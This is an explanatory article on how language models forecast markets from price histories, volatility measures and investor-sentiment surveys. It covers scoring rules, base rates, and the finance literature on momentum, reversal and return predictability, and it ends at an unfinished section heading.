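# Market indices, price history and investor sentiment as inputs to language-model forecasts

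## What the model is given and how its forecast is judged

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Many people now ask language models what financial markets will do next, and they usually include some market data. For example, a user might paste in the last twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and the current level of the VIX, which measures how much option traders expect the S&P 500 to move. The user might then ask whether the S&P 500 will be higher in a month. The model might answer "up, with 65% confidence" and give a paragraph of reasons.

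If the index does rise, the model may have found something in the twelve returns, or it might have answered "up" whatever the user pasted in. One outcome can't show which, and the difference matters to anyone who acts on the answer. According to notes on a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green (Princeton, 2026), 57% of investors use AI for stock analysis and research, and around a third of them use it to make final buy or sell decisions.

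### Prices, returns and sentiment

A price is what a share costs at a given moment. A return is the percentage change in a price over a stated period, so a share that goes from $50 to $52 in a week has a weekly return of 4%. Researchers often prefer the log return, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old one (3.9% in this case), because log returns can be added across periods. A year's log return is the sum of its twelve monthly ones. The price history is the sequence of past prices or returns that a forecaster receives.

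Forecasts of prices look much more accurate than forecasts of returns. An index that stands at 6,000 today will almost certainly stand near 6,000 tomorrow, so repeating today's figure gets very close. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that such a forecast often has a very small error and is meaningless for trading. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested programs trained on numerical sequences rather than language models. Every model's forecast price levels correlated with the actual levels at more than 0.9996, but a forecast of no change scored higher. When Upadhyay scored the same kind of forecasts on returns over 5 to 120 minutes, none of 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat the no-change forecast.

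A market index is a weighted average of many share prices. Its volatility is the standard deviation of its returns, usually quoted per year. The VIX measures the expected volatility of the S&P 500 only; the Dow Jones and the Nasdaq-100 have their own gauges, the VXD and the VXN (*Modeling Stock Returns and Volatility Using Bivariate Gamma Generalized Laplace Law*, 2026). A VIX of 16 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16% over a year, or 16/√12 ≈ 4.6% over a month. It indicates the likely size of a move, but not whether the move will be up or down.

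Investor sentiment is how optimistic or pessimistic investors are. Researchers measure it from surveys, market data (many people read the VIX as a gauge of fear) or the tone of text. The best-known survey comes from the American Association of Individual Investors, which has asked its members every week since 1987 whether they are bullish, bearish or neutral about the stock market over the next six months. The usual summary is the bullish percentage minus the bearish one. For text, Zhang and Zhang describe a common procedure in which a language model labels headlines as positive, negative or neutral and a second step converts the labels into a trading signal.

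### How the data reach the model

The simplest method is to put numbers in the prompt. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a file of twelve monthly S&P 500 returns. They asked it the survey question above and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 1. In another experiment, they gave the model a grid of twelve weekly returns for each of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank the shares by their return in the following week.

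They also tried giving the model a candlestick chart for each share, showing the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of every day, with green for days that closed above the open and red for days that closed below it. All charts started at $100. The model had to work out the returns from the image before it could rank the shares.

The third route is a tool, a function the model can call to fetch data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, built a test environment with 11 tools covering 500 American shares and about 2.1 million news articles. The model receives a company, a decision date and a horizon of between one and 126 trading days. It looks up prices, technical indicators, market context or news from before that date, then submits one forecast of the log return. A bad result is harder to interpret with tools than with a prompt,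 because the model may never have looked at the input in question. Before training, the smaller of the two models that Guo and colleagues trained made a median of 4 calls per task, and only 6% of its queries were for news. After training, the median rose to 17 calls.

### Four kinds of forecast and their scores

Depending on the experiment, the model forecasts a return, a direction, a ranking or a probability. Each type of forecast has its own usual score, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

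For directions the score is the hit rate:

hit rate = correct directions ÷ all forecasts

It ignores size entirely. Missing a fall of 0.1% costs as much as missing a crash. The hit rate also moves very little with real skill. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) derives the relation for forecasts and returns that both average zero and follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve). If r is the correlation between them, then

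hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.1, which would be respectable in this field, gives a hit rate of just 53.2%, and distinguishing that from chance takes many forecasts.

For rankings the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. With n shares, and d the gap between a share's forecast rank and its actual rank,

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Squaring the rank differences makes large misplacements lower the score sharply. A forecaster who ranks eight of ten shares correctly but swaps the best and the worst scores only 0.02. Finance papers often average this kind of correlation over many dates and call it the information coefficient. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) uses such a score because it disregards absolute levels and is less sensitive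 to outliers. A general rise in the market therefore can't inflate the score.

That protection holds when the ranking compares different shares at one date. Upadhyay found that ranking different moments of a single day can give misleading scores. A trivial rule that always bets on a return to the mean scored +0.35 at the 30-minute horizon, and price paths with randomly assigned ups and downs reproduced about 95% of that figure. This happens because the high points on any finished path, even a random one, tend to come before falls.

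For returns the standard score is the out-of-sample R-squared, where "out of sample" means on data that played no part in building the forecast:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual return − forecast)² ÷ Σ(actual return − historical average)²

The historical average uses only returns known at the time. A value of zero means the forecast did no better than this average, and a negative value means it did worse. *Non-Stationary Dividend-Price Ratios* (2019) credits the measure to Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), which found that many forecasting regressions could beat the historical average under weak restrictions. The gains were small but still useful to an investor who weighs return against risk.

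The same forecast can get different scores depending on the benchmark used in the score's denominator. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which builds market forecasts from ChatGPT's reading of news, uses the average of all returns since the start of its sample. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses the average over a moving window, and *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* uses zero.

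Probabilities call for the Brier score. With p the stated probability, and the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who states 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who always states 50% scores 0.25. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) applies the score to questions such as whether a company's share price will exceed its current value on a later date. Murphy mainly reports a rescaled version, the Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this index, always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

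### The base rate, or why "up" is a good guess

Each of these scores needs a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show skill. For the direction of an index, the right starting point is the base rate, the fraction of periods in which the index goes up. A coin toss is unsuitable because share prices have tended to rise.

Suppose that an index's log returns follow a normal distribution with an average of 7% a year (the drift) and a volatility of 16%. Over T years the drift adds up to 0.07 × T, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, to 0.16 × √T. The chance of a rise is therefore

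Φ(0.07T ÷ 0.16√T) = Φ(0.4375 × √T)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At short horizons the noise swamps the drift. At longer ones the drift gradually wins.

| Period | Chance of a rise, and hit rate of "always up" | Correlation a driftless forecaster needs for the same hit rate | Brier score for stating the base rate | Brier score for stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
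| One trading day | 51% | 0.03 | 0.250 | 0.49 |
| 21 trading days | 55% | 0.16 | 0.248 | 0.45 |
| Six months | 62% | 0.37 | 0.235 | 0.38 |
| One year | 67% | 0.51 | 0.221 | 0.33 |

At a one-year horizon, a forecaster who always says "up" is right about 67% of the time. In a market without drift, matching that hit rate would require predictions that correlate at 0.51 with returns, which nobody achieves. The Brier score penalizes the false certainty of always saying "up", but a forecaster who gives a 67% chance of a rise every time, without looking at any data, still scores better than one who always gives 50%.

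The S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of trading days from 1951 to 2024, according to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), somewhat more than the calculated 51%. Actual daily returns don't follow a normal distribution, and the index's average fall has been larger than its average rise. The share of rising days also varied from year to year, from 59.7% in 2019 to 43.0% in 2022, so a test confined to 2019 would have overstated the skill of a forecaster who usually predicted rises.

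Language models tend to predict gains too often. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, five models without the special training predicted gains in 69% to 76% of tasks, while only 51% of the returns were positive. In a sample with more rising prices, the same bias would have produced a higher hit rate.

The calculation also shows how volatility could affect the direction of returns. If volatility doubles to 32% and the drift stays at 7%, the chance of a rise over 21 days drops from 55% to 52.5%. In practice the drift may change too, but Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, find support for a link between volatility and direction in monthly US market returns. Their method forecasts the sign of the return given its size, and it beat ordinary linear regression on new data.

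Drift is one of several things that can make a forecaster look right without foresight. A forecaster who extends the latest trend will do well as long as the market keeps trending. A language model tested on past data may recall the outcomes because its training text covered the period. A portfolio built on a model's picks may make money just because it holds shares while the whole market rises.

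### Predicting, being used and helping

The claim that a model forecasts well from market data involves three questions. Does the input have predictive content, meaning that it improves forecasts of data not used in building them? Does the model use the input? And does using it improve the model's forecast?

Testing whether an input has predictive content doesn't require a language model. Finance researchers have studied this question for decades, partly to test the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect available information. An experimenter can test whether a model uses the input by changing or removing it, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the forecast changes. To find out whether the input helps, the experimenter also has to score both sets of forecasts against what happened.

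A model can use a predictive input in the wrong direction, as GPT-4o did in the ranking experiment by Chen and colleagues. The weekly returns had some predictive content, since shares that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards. GPT-4o gave the latest week by far the most weight, but it ranked recent winners high, and its rankings ended up negatively related to the returns that followed. Testing only whether the input was predictive and whether the model used it would have missed this error.

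Whether an input helps depends on what other information the forecaster already has. Murphy reports that base rates improved a simple baseline that used no language model, but had a negligible effect on a forecasting agent (a language model that searches and calls tools before it answers), because the agent found better data through its own searches. Prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, did substantially improve the same agent's forecasts of those events.

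The accuracy of a forecast depends on the model as well as the evidence it is given. Guo and colleagues took the evidence their trained model had retrieved, removed the model's reasoning, and gave the evidence to the same model as it was before training. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, with 0 for the wrong direction and more points the closer the predicted size was to the real one; a forecast of +3% for a share that gained 5% earns 75. With the trained model's evidence, the untrained model scored 31.2, up from 23.1 with its own, while the trained model scored 44.6. Guo and colleagues had kept only tasks in which the available evidence pointed towards the actual move, so the scores are a poor guide to forecasting in general, but on those tasks the untrained model failed to use much of the useful information it was given.

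## What past prices can predict

Economists were testing whether past prices predict later ones long before language models existed. Their results limit how well any model can forecast from a price history. If twelve monthly returns contain almost no information about the thirteenth, no model can forecast it well from those returns alone.

### Why easy patterns should disappear

If a share reliably rose every Friday, traders who noticed would buy on Thursday. Their buying would push up Thursday's price and shrink Friday's rise until it was too small to be worth trading on. Anyone can look up past prices at almost no cost, so patterns in them should be among the first to disappear.

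This is the idea behind the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and distinguished three versions by the information involved. In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the history of past prices. In the semi-strong form, they also reflect other public information, such as earnings announcements. In the strong form, they also reflect information that only a few people, such as a company's managers, know. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* extends the weak form to other indicators that come from the market itself, which would include the VIX.

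"Fully reflect" is too vague to test, so Fama made it more precise. In an efficient market, the average return on a share equals the return that investors require for holding it given what they know, whatever that information is. The required return can be positive, so the upward drift of share prices doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

The random-walk model makes the stricter assumption that every return is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. In such a market, past returns would still be the best guide to the distribution's average and spread, but their order would carry no information, so shuffling the twelve monthly returns would not make a forecast less accurate.

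Tests of market efficiency face what Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. To show that prices are wrong, a researcher needs a model of what the right prices would be. If shares earn high returns after recessions, investors may have panicked and sold too cheaply, or they may reasonably demand more for taking risks in bad times. Fama (1991) concluded in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the 1970 review, that precise inferences about how efficient markets are will probably remain impossible. A forecaster who only wants to be right can ignore this problem, but someone who trades on the forecast can't, because the extra return may be payment for a risk.

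Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that perfect efficiency can't last if information costs money. If prices revealed everything the best-informed traders knew, nobody would pay for research, since they could get the same knowledge from the price for free. But without research, prices would contain no information, and research would become profitable again.

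In their model, a share's return is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Random changes in the supply of shares keep the price from giving θ away completely. Traders keep switching between buying the information and going without until both groups do equally well. At that point, as long as some traders buy the information and others don't,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

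where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.01, the price captures 98% of the variation in θ. If the information costs ten times as much, the price captures only 78%. By this reasoning, past prices should hold very little unused information, and a pattern that survives should be expensive or risky to exploit.

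### Days and weeks

The variance-ratio test checks for a random walk without assuming any particular pattern. If weekly returns are unrelated to one another, their variances add up, so the variance of two-week returns is twice that of one-week returns. The test computes

variance ratio = variance of q-week returns ÷ (q × variance of one-week returns)

The variance ratio is the variance of q-week returns divided by q times the variance of one-week returns. It equals 1 for a random walk. A ratio above 1 means that moves tend to continue, and one below 1 that they tend to reverse. For q = 2, the ratio is roughly 1 plus the correlation between one week's return and the next week's (the autocorrelation).

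*Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) applied the test to 1,216 weeks of American returns from 1962 to 1985. For an index that gives every share the same weight, the two-week ratio was 1.30, so the autocorrelation was about 0.30. By the formula in the previous section, this gives a hit rate of about 60% for whether next week's return will be above or below its average, which is very high for this field.

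Most of the predictability came from small companies. The autocorrelation was 0.42 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. When Lo and MacKinlay weighted companies by their market value, as the S&P 500 does, the evidence against a random walk was much weaker and came mainly from the first half of the period.

Some of the pattern could be an illusion created by stale prices. A small company's share may not trade for a day or two, so its last recorded price reflects the market's news late, and an index full of such prices appears to trend. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this effect is too small to explain their result. If 10% of shares failed to trade on a typical day, the autocorrelation created would be only 0.021, and even an unrealistic 50% would create just 0.17. Trading conditions do seem to matter, though. *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random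 Walk Behavior of Stock Prices* (Yilmaz, 2005) reports similar tests on moving windows of data up to 2003, which found that prices tended towards a random walk as companies' size and liquidity (the ease of trading their shares) increased.

Unlike the index, single shares don't trend from week to week. Across 625 shares with complete records, Lo and MacKinlay found an average weekly autocorrelation of −0.03, so someone who always bet on a reversal would be right 51% of the time. An index can trend even though its members don't, because most of a share's weekly movement is specific to the company and cancels out in a large average. Autocorrelation in single shares' daily returns is even weaker. In the evidence Fama reviewed in 1991, the averages were rarely below −0.01.

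A forecaster can do better by comparing shares with one another. Lehmann (1988), in *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency*, simulated a strategy that each week bought the shares that had done worse than average the week before and sold short those that had done better. Selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall. For every dollar on each side, the strategy earned 1.79 cents a week before costs. It made money in 93% of 1,276 weeks and in all 49 half-year periods. This pattern, called short-term reversal, looks like a failure of weak-form market efficiency.

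However, part of the profit came from how exchanges record prices. Dealers sell a share at a slightly higher price than they pay for it, and the last trade of the day can happen at either price. A share that closes at the higher price looks like a winner, then seems to fall the following week. Lehmann reduced this bias by using only the first four days of the week to rank shares, which lowered the profit to 1.21 cents.

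The strategy also traded about three dollars' worth of shares a week for every dollar invested. Over six months, the four-day version earned 31 cents per dollar before costs. It earned 24 cents if every trade cost 0.1%, and less than one cent if every trade cost 0.4%, roughly what a discount broker then charged a private investor. Lehmann thought floor traders and large money managers could have exploited the pattern. The profit may also have been payment for buying from people who had to sell a lot of shares quickly. Such sales make the price dip, and the buyer profits when it rebounds.

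### Months and years

*Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns* (Jegadeesh, 1990) found that a share's return in one month was negatively related to its return the next month, but positively related to its returns further ahead, particularly twelve months ahead. Jegadeesh used these relations to forecast each share's return, then sorted shares into ten groups by forecast. From 1934 to 1987, the top group beat the bottom group by 2.49 percentage points a month in abnormal returns, the part of returns that a standard model of risk doesn't explain.

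Lehmann's results also show the change of sign. Buying a single week's losers four weeks later still made a small profit, but buying them thirteen weeks or a full year later lost money. Anyone reading a price history therefore has to treat the last few weeks and the preceding months in opposite ways. In the ranking experiment, GPT-4o mistakenly extended the trend at the lag where individual shares tend to reverse.

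The best-known study of momentum is Jegadeesh and Titman's *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993). Every month from 1965 to 1989, they ranked American shares by their returns over the past 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. They bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short and held both for 3 to 12 months. With six months of ranking and six of holding, the strategy earned 0.95% a month. The best version earned 1.49% a month by ranking shares on twelve months of returns, waiting a week to avoid the short-term reversal, and holding for three months. Ranking on three months and holding for three, without the wait, earned only 0.32% a month, which could have been chance.

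In the six-month version, past winners went on to gain 1.74% a month, while past losers gained 0.79%. Momentum was a pattern in relative returns, so a forecaster who predicted that past losers would keep falling would have got the average direction wrong.

Jegadeesh and Titman attributed the profits to slow reactions to news about individual companies. Greater exposure to the market couldn't explain them, because the losers moved with the market more strongly than the winners did. The strategy that ranked stocks over six months gained 9.5% in its first twelve months, then lost more than half of that gain over the next two years.

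Forecasting a single index requires a different kind of momentum, since there is nothing to rank the index against. Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen (2012), in *Time series momentum*, tested whether an asset's own past return predicts its future return, using 58 futures and forward contracts on share indices, currencies, commodities and bonds. They reported that returns persisted for one to twelve months before partly reversing. A strategy that bought contracts that had risen over the past year and sold those that had fallen earned substantial returns.

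Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Time-series momentum*, re-examined the same markets and found much less predictability. For each of 55 assets, they regressed the monthly return on the return over the previous twelve months. Only 8 assets showed a significant positive relation at the 10% level, and in 17 the relation was negative. The average R-squared, the share of the variation in returns that the regression explained, was 0.39%. They then estimated the relation on data up to 1999, updated it as new months came in, and forecast returns from 2000 to 2015. For 45 of the 55 assets, the forecasts were less accurate than the historical average.

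The earlier study, by Moskowitz and colleagues, found such strong evidence because it pooled all the assets in one regression. Some assets have higher average returns than others, so they tend to have high returns both in the past year and in the next month. Pooling turns this into an apparent trend even if nobody could have timed any of the assets. The pooled regression had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 4.34, where 2 usually counts as significant. Huang and colleagues simulated how large it would have to be to be significant in data like these, and got 4.83 with one method and 12.53 with another.

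Huang and colleagues also compared the trend strategy with one that ignored trends and bought any asset whose average return over its whole history was positive. The two performed almost the same. This again reflects the base rate, because in markets that usually rise, a rule that follows the trend usually bets on a rise. Their simulations also showed that a weak trend effect would be hard to distinguish from none, so the results don't rule out a small one. But they undermine the idea that last year's return reliably predicts next month's.

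Over several years, prices might swing back towards some underlying value. This could happen even if daily returns looked random. Suppose that 99.9% of any gap between price and value remains from one day to the next, and that the value itself doesn't change. The correlation between consecutive returns of k days is then

−(1 − 0.999^k) ÷ 2

For single days this is −0.0005, which is too small to detect. For three-year returns it is about −0.27. Fama and the economist Kenneth French did find correlations of −0.25 to −0.4 for three- to five-year returns on American portfolios from 1926 to 1985. But Fama reported in 1991 that the pattern disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940. Sixty years contain only twelve separate five-year periods, so a single depression can produce the whole result.

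### Forecasting the whole market

Researchers have been more hopeful about predictors that compare the index with something else, such as the dividend-price ratio, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current index level. Low ratios, which mean prices are high relative to dividends, have tended to be followed by low returns. Researchers usually try to predict the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on safe short-term government debt.

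In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Goyal and Welch tested many of these predictors, including dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates and consumption. Most had looked good in-sample, meaning on the same data that researchers had used to estimate the relation. But none would have helped an investor who had only the data available at the time.

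One reason for the gap is statistical. A jump in the index produces a high return and simultaneously lowers the dividend-price ratio, which then stays low for years. *Efficient tests of stock return predictability* (Campbell and Yogo, 2006) showed that conventional tests can find predictability too often when they use slow-moving predictors of this kind.

Campbell and Thompson replied that the forecasts failed partly because they had been allowed to take absurd values. A regression on a short sample might imply that cheap shares earn less than expensive ones, or that investors expect to lose money by holding shares. Their own regressions beat the historical average once weak restrictions ruled out such results. The working-paper version, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* (2008), adds that even a predictor with a real and stable relation to returns is quite likely to perform badly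 for a long time. It is therefore hard to prove that a predictor is useless, and a bad decade isn't enough to do so.

Later researchers proposed better methods. In *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (2008), Ferreira and Santa-Clara forecast the dividend yield, earnings growth and growth in the price-earnings ratio separately, then added the forecasts together. They reported out-of-sample R-squared values of nearly 1.6% for monthly returns and 16.7% for yearly returns.

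The latest large review, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), is less encouraging. It tested 29 newer predictors from 26 papers, along with the 17 original ones, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, although the samples included the years of data in which they were first found. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, which leaves fewer than ten of the 29. Only a small number of predictors performed reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

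### What a small R-squared is worth

An R-squared of 1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome, since the correlation is the square root of R-squared. The formula in the previous section converts that correlation into a hit rate.

| R-squared | Correlation | Hit rate without drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39% (average in Huang and colleagues, in-sample) | 0.06 | 52.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 52.3% |
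| 1% | 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 1.6% (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, monthly) | 0.13 | 54.0% |
| 16.7% (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, yearly) | 0.41 | 63.4% |

These hit rates assume that forecasts and returns both average zero. Real indices drift upwards, which makes the gain in predicting direction much smaller. For the index in the previous section's base-rate table, always saying "up" is right in 55.0% of months. A forecaster with an R-squared of 1% on top of the drift would say "up" in about 90% of months, because the signal is rarely strong enough to outweigh the drift. In the other 10%, the forecaster would say "down" and be right about 52% of the time, for an overall hit rate of 55.4%.

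So the hit rate of a forecaster with respectable skill is less than half a percentage point higher than that of one with no skill. Telling the two apart, with the usual margin of two standard errors, would take over 2,000 years of monthly forecasts. A test of a language model on a few dozen months is far too short to detect skill of this size. If the model's hit rate is far above the base rate, luck or leaked information is a more likely explanation than foresight.

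The same skill can still be worth money, because an investor can hold more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low. Suppose shares return 5% a year more than safe assets, with a volatility of 16%. The squared ratio of monthly excess return to monthly volatility is then about 0.8%. With an R-squared of 0.5%, an investor who scales holdings in proportion to the forecast would earn an excess return about 60% higher than one who ignores it, while taking about 27% more risk. This is why Campbell and Thompson considered such small gains useful. The calculation leaves out trading costs and assumes, unrealistically, that the investor knows the true relation between the forecast and returns.

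### Costs and decay

Costs matter most for patterns that require frequent trading. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a strategy that earns 0.30% a day would gain 112.7% over 252 trading days, but a cost of 0.10% a day would reduce the gain to 65.5%. That cost isn't extreme. For one week in October 2025, they estimated the extra cost of trading shares in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, at about 0.1% for the median company and 0.2% on average. Lo and MacKinlay also found the strongest autocorrelation in smaller companies, so the most predictable returns were among the hardest to earn after costs.

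One reason a published pattern may fade is that it was never real. In 1967 Robert Levy reported high returns from buying shares that stood well above their average price over the previous 27 weeks. He had tried 68 trading rules before settling on this one, and with that many attempts, some rule was bound to look good by chance. Jegadeesh and Titman recount that two other researchers then tested the rule, mostly on years outside Levy's sample, and found that it did no better than buying shares and holding them.

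Alternatively, the pattern was real and traders competed it away. Lehmann noted in 1988 that investment firms were already selling products that exploited reversals, and expected them to eliminate the opportunity. The review by Goyal and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, since a predictor would stop working in either case. Either way, the effect sizes reported in the original papers are probably too high for forecasts made today. A language model's forecasts can have the same problem, since the model may have read those papers in training and can easily repeat a pattern that has stopped working.

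Zhang and Zhang suggest that markets may alternate between periods in which prices follow a random walk with drift and periods in which they don't. This might reconcile some of the conflicting studies, but it would help forecasters only if they could recognise the current period before it ended.

### Volatility is easier

Past prices predict the size of market moves far better than their direction. Days tend to be about as volatile as the days just before them, a pattern known as volatility clustering. By 1988 the evidence for this was strong enough that Lo and MacKinlay designed their test of the random walk to work even when volatility changed over time. Otherwise they might have rejected the random walk only because volatility changed, a reason they considered uninteresting.

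A simple and common way to forecast volatility updates yesterday's estimate with the latest return:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

If the estimated volatility is 1% a day and the index then falls 5%, the estimate for the next day rises to 1.56%. A 5% gain would have the same effect, because squaring removes the sign. If the following days are calm, half of the jump in variance fades in about 11 trading days.

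Competition doesn't remove this pattern, because knowing that tomorrow will be turbulent doesn't tell anyone whether to buy or sell shares. Efficiency in Fama's sense restricts the average return but allows the spread of returns to vary. Traders can bet on volatility through options, so option prices reflect their volatility forecasts, and the VIX is calculated from those prices. Trend-followers use volatility forecasts too. Moskowitz and colleagues took smaller positions in an asset when its volatility was high, and a later study cited by Huang and colleagues found that the strategy's profits depended on this adjustment, without which it did no better than buying and holding.

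In practice, forecasting the size of a move is very different from forecasting its direction. In the previous section's example, doubling the index's volatility to 32% hardly changes its chance of rising over a month, but raises the chance of a fall of more than 10% from 0.8% to about 11%. For a question about a large fall, recent volatility is among the most useful inputs.

The table below lists the patterns by horizon. A plus sign means that moves tend to continue, and a minus sign means that they tend to reverse. The profits are before trading costs and come from the original samples.

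| Horizon | Pattern | Sign | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day, single shares | Almost none | Mostly − | Average autocorrelation rarely below −0.01 |
| Next week, shares compared with one another | Short-term reversal | − | 1.2 to 1.8 cents a week per dollar on each side |
| Next week, equal-weighted index | Continuation, mainly in small companies | + | Autocorrelation of 0.30 |
| Next month, single shares | Short-term reversal | − | Highly significant; with longer lags, 2.49 points a month between extreme groups |
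| Next 3 to 12 months, shares compared with one another | Momentum | + | About 1% a month |
| Next month, from an asset's own past year | Time-series momentum | + (disputed) | Average R-squared of 0.39% in-sample; worse than the historical average on new data for 45 of 55 assets |
| Second and third year after ranking | Partial reversal of momentum | − | More than half of the first year's 9.5% gain |
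| Next 3 to 5 years, diversified portfolios | Long-term reversal | − (disputed) | Autocorrelation of −0.25 to −0.4; absent without 1926 to 1940 |
| Volatility over the next days and weeks | Volatility clustering | + | With the 0.94 rule, half of a shock remains after about 11 trading days |

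## What investor sentiment adds

Past returns contain little information about the market's direction, so forecasters often add a measure of investor sentiment. Sentiment could affect returns in two opposite ways. Optimistic investors may push prices too high, in which case prices should later fall and high sentiment should precede low returns. But optimism may also spread gradually and bring in new buyers, in which case high sentiment should precede high returns for a while. Unusually bullish sentiment is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which effect is stronger over the forecast horizon. It may be of no use if investors are bullish only because the market has just risen, since the price history already includes that rise.

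### What investors tell surveys

Suppose 45% of respondents to the weekly survey by the American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) are bullish, 30% are bearish and the rest are neutral. The bullish share minus the bearish share is then +15 points. That is an ordinary reading, though it sounds optimistic. From 1987 to 2011, the average was +8.5 points, with a standard deviation of 15.7 and a range from −41 to +50.

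*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares the AAII survey with five others. Some of the surveys ask for a percentage return and others only whether the market will rise or fall, but the answers still tended to move together, with an average correlation of 0.43 between surveys. When investors reported more optimism, they also put more money into share funds (the correlation was 0.69 for the Gallup survey and 0.42 for AAII), so their answers seem to have reflected what they believed.

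Greenwood and Shleifer then tested how well the market's return over the previous twelve months explained each survey. They also compared the surveys with estimates of returns from economists' models, including the dividend-price ratio and a forecast that combined that ratio with three measures based on interest rates.

| Survey | Who answers | Variation explained by the past year's return | Correlation with the dividend-price ratio | Correlation with the composite forecast |
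|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Individual investors | 61% | −0.33 | −0.57 |
| Graham-Harvey | Finance chiefs of large companies | 13% | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| AAII | The association's members | 14% | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Investors Intelligence | Over 120 investment newsletters, which its editors classify | 19% | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| Shiller | Wealthy individuals | 0.2% | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| Michigan (only 22 surveys) | Consumers | 19% | −0.57 | −0.81 |

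The Gallup survey mostly reflects the past year's return. The AAII survey reflects it less, but a twelve-month window understates how much the survey overlaps with past returns, because AAII members react mainly to the last few months. When Greenwood and Shleifer gave older returns less weight, the best fit for AAII gave each quarter only 39% of the weight of the quarter after it, and past returns explained 22% of the variation in the survey. Once the regression included past returns and the price-dividend ratio, earnings growth and unemployment explained almost nothing more.

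That leaves most of the AAII survey unexplained, but the unexplained part doesn't seem to help much with forecasting. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the survey answers into percentage returns and used them to predict the market's return, minus the return on safe assets, over the next twelve months. If investors were right on average, an extra point of expected return would go with an extra point of actual return. In the AAII survey, it went with an actual return 1.7 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the R-squared was 1.5%.

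An extra point in the Gallup measure went with returns 2.0 points lower over one year, again not clearly different from zero. *The Return of Survey Expectations* (Shleifer, 2019) describes the one-year relation as negative but statistically insignificant. Over three years, returns were 7.5 points lower, a highly significant result, but the Gallup data started in 1996 and so cover only about five separate three-year periods, including two crashes.

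Investors' expectations were badly timed at both extremes. In a draft of the same paper, Greenwood and Shleifer report that the highest Gallup expectation, a 14.3% return over the next year, came in January 2000, two months before the dot-com boom peaked. The lowest, 3.9%, came in February 2009, a month before the market hit its financial-crisis low.

The negative correlations with model-based returns are also evidence that investors extrapolate, expecting higher returns after high returns. According to Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021), several other studies found that surveyed investors expect higher returns in good times, while standard models require them to expect lower returns. However, the models are an imperfect benchmark, because the composite forecast uses predictors of the kind that Goyal and Welch found unreliable on new data, and Greenwood and Shleifer estimated it with hindsight.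 The surveys' failure to predict high returns doesn't depend on the models, and it is the more important result for a forecaster.

Optimism about single companies has a clearer record. Shleifer reports that from 1981 to 2015, the 10% of shares with the highest analyst forecasts of long-term earnings growth returned 3% on average in the following year. The 10% with the lowest forecasts returned 15%. Analysts had raised their forecasts for the high-forecast group after years of rising earnings, and later had to cut them.

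The AAII survey partly repeats information that a language model already gets from a price history. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's market forecasts, like those of AAII members, gave the most weight to the latest returns, so a model may make the same mistake as the members even without seeing the survey.

### Mood inferred from market data

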